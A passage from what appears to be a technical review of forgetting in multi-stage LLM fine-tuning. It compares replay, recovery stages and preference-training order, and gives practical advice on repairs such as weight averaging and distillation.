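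| Recovery at the end | Student from every stage | 139 | 48.64 |
| Replay (7 steps per stage), then recovery | Student from every stage | 167 | 49.14 |
| All five skills trained together | All five specialists | 208 | 49.02 |

The last four scores are too close to rank, because repeated training runs of the same method differed by up to 0.75 points. Replay from the previous student can therefore do about as well as a recovery stage if every older skill gets enough steps. When seven replay steps per stage had to cover all the older skills, safety training got only one in the whole run.

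When each older skill gets its own replay steps, the total grows quickly with the number of stages. At seven steps per older skill, five stages need 70 replay steps and ten stages need 315. A recovery stage grows only in proportion to the number of skills, but developers must store a model from every stage. Both methods also lower the score on instruction following, the newest skill, by about a point.

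A previous student used as the teacher can pass on only the abilities it still has, so the next student will lack the others too. Some apparent losses were changes in answer format. After maths training, the score on a set of logic stories fell from 46.7 to 35.6, mainly because the model had begun to put its answers in a box, a format the scorer didn't parse.

Neither November study used specialists trained on human preference pairs, so both are only indirect evidence about preference fine-tuning.

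### Earlier preferences fade unevenly

Preferences learned in one stage of training can also fade in the next. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) used DPO and LoRA to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on one objective and then another, and tested it on both objectives after each stage.

The margin in the table is how much training widened the gap between chosen and rejected responses, relative to the original model. Accuracy is the share of pairs whose gap widened, so 50 percent means no overall preference.

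| Dataset | First objective, then second | Margin on the first: before second stage | After | Accuracy on the first (%): before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Helpful, then harmless | 0.73 | 0.23 | 66.1 | 55.4 |
| HH-RLHF | Harmless, then helpful | 0.93 | 0.71 | 67.0 | 61.4 |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity, then coherence | 4.05 | 3.78 | 86.1 | 80.1 |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence, then verbosity | 0.93 | 0.72 | 66.0 | 57.0 |
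| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmless, then helpful | 14.07 | 16.93 | 95.6 | 95.9 |

The change in margin ranges from a 69 percent loss to a 20 percent gain. Training order matters, since helpfulness lost far more when harmlessness was trained second than harmlessness did in the reverse order. Signal strength also seems to matter, because the harmlessness preference with by far the largest margin didn't fade at all.

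Margin and accuracy can also fall by different amounts. Coherence lost only 22 percent of its margin, but its accuracy fell from 16 points above neutral to 7. The preference had disappeared in some pairs and grown stronger in others, which the average margin doesn't show.

Bhandari and colleagues found that the gradients of the two objectives were nearly perpendicular, so direct conflict between them probably wasn't the main cause of the drift. If so, projecting one gradient away from the other would do little to protect the model's abilities. However, they measured only the adapter's weights and scored fixed texts rather than the model's own output.

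A developer who runs several preference stages should retest the model on every earlier objective after each stage, and replay training data only for those on which its performance has dropped.

### When to use each repair

**A different prompt** is the first thing to try, since the ability may be suppressed rather than lost. If a prompt reliably restores it and users never have to supply that prompt, the model may need no further training.

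**Weight averaging** suits cases where the model has lost a moderate amount of ability across many areas and developers can accept losing some of the preference gain. They can test five or six values of λ in the time one more training run would take, then check the chosen model on fresh test items. It is a poor choice when the preference gain includes safety behaviour that must stay at full strength.

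**Distillation from an earlier checkpoint** is better when the lost abilities are few enough to list and collect prompts for, or when no value of λ meets both targets. The preference-trained model should also serve as a teacher, on preference prompts, so that the repair does not undo the gain from preference training. The original model should also teach on some prompts well outside the damaged tasks.

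Replay with the previous model as teacher makes sense when more training stages are coming, especially if storing every checkpoint is impractical. Merging at every step also has to happen during training, so it can be used in the next run but can't repair a finished model.

None of these repairs can restore an ability that no stored checkpoint has, so developers would have to train the model on it again. A repair can also do damage, so developers should rerun every retention and safety test afterwards, including those the model passed before.
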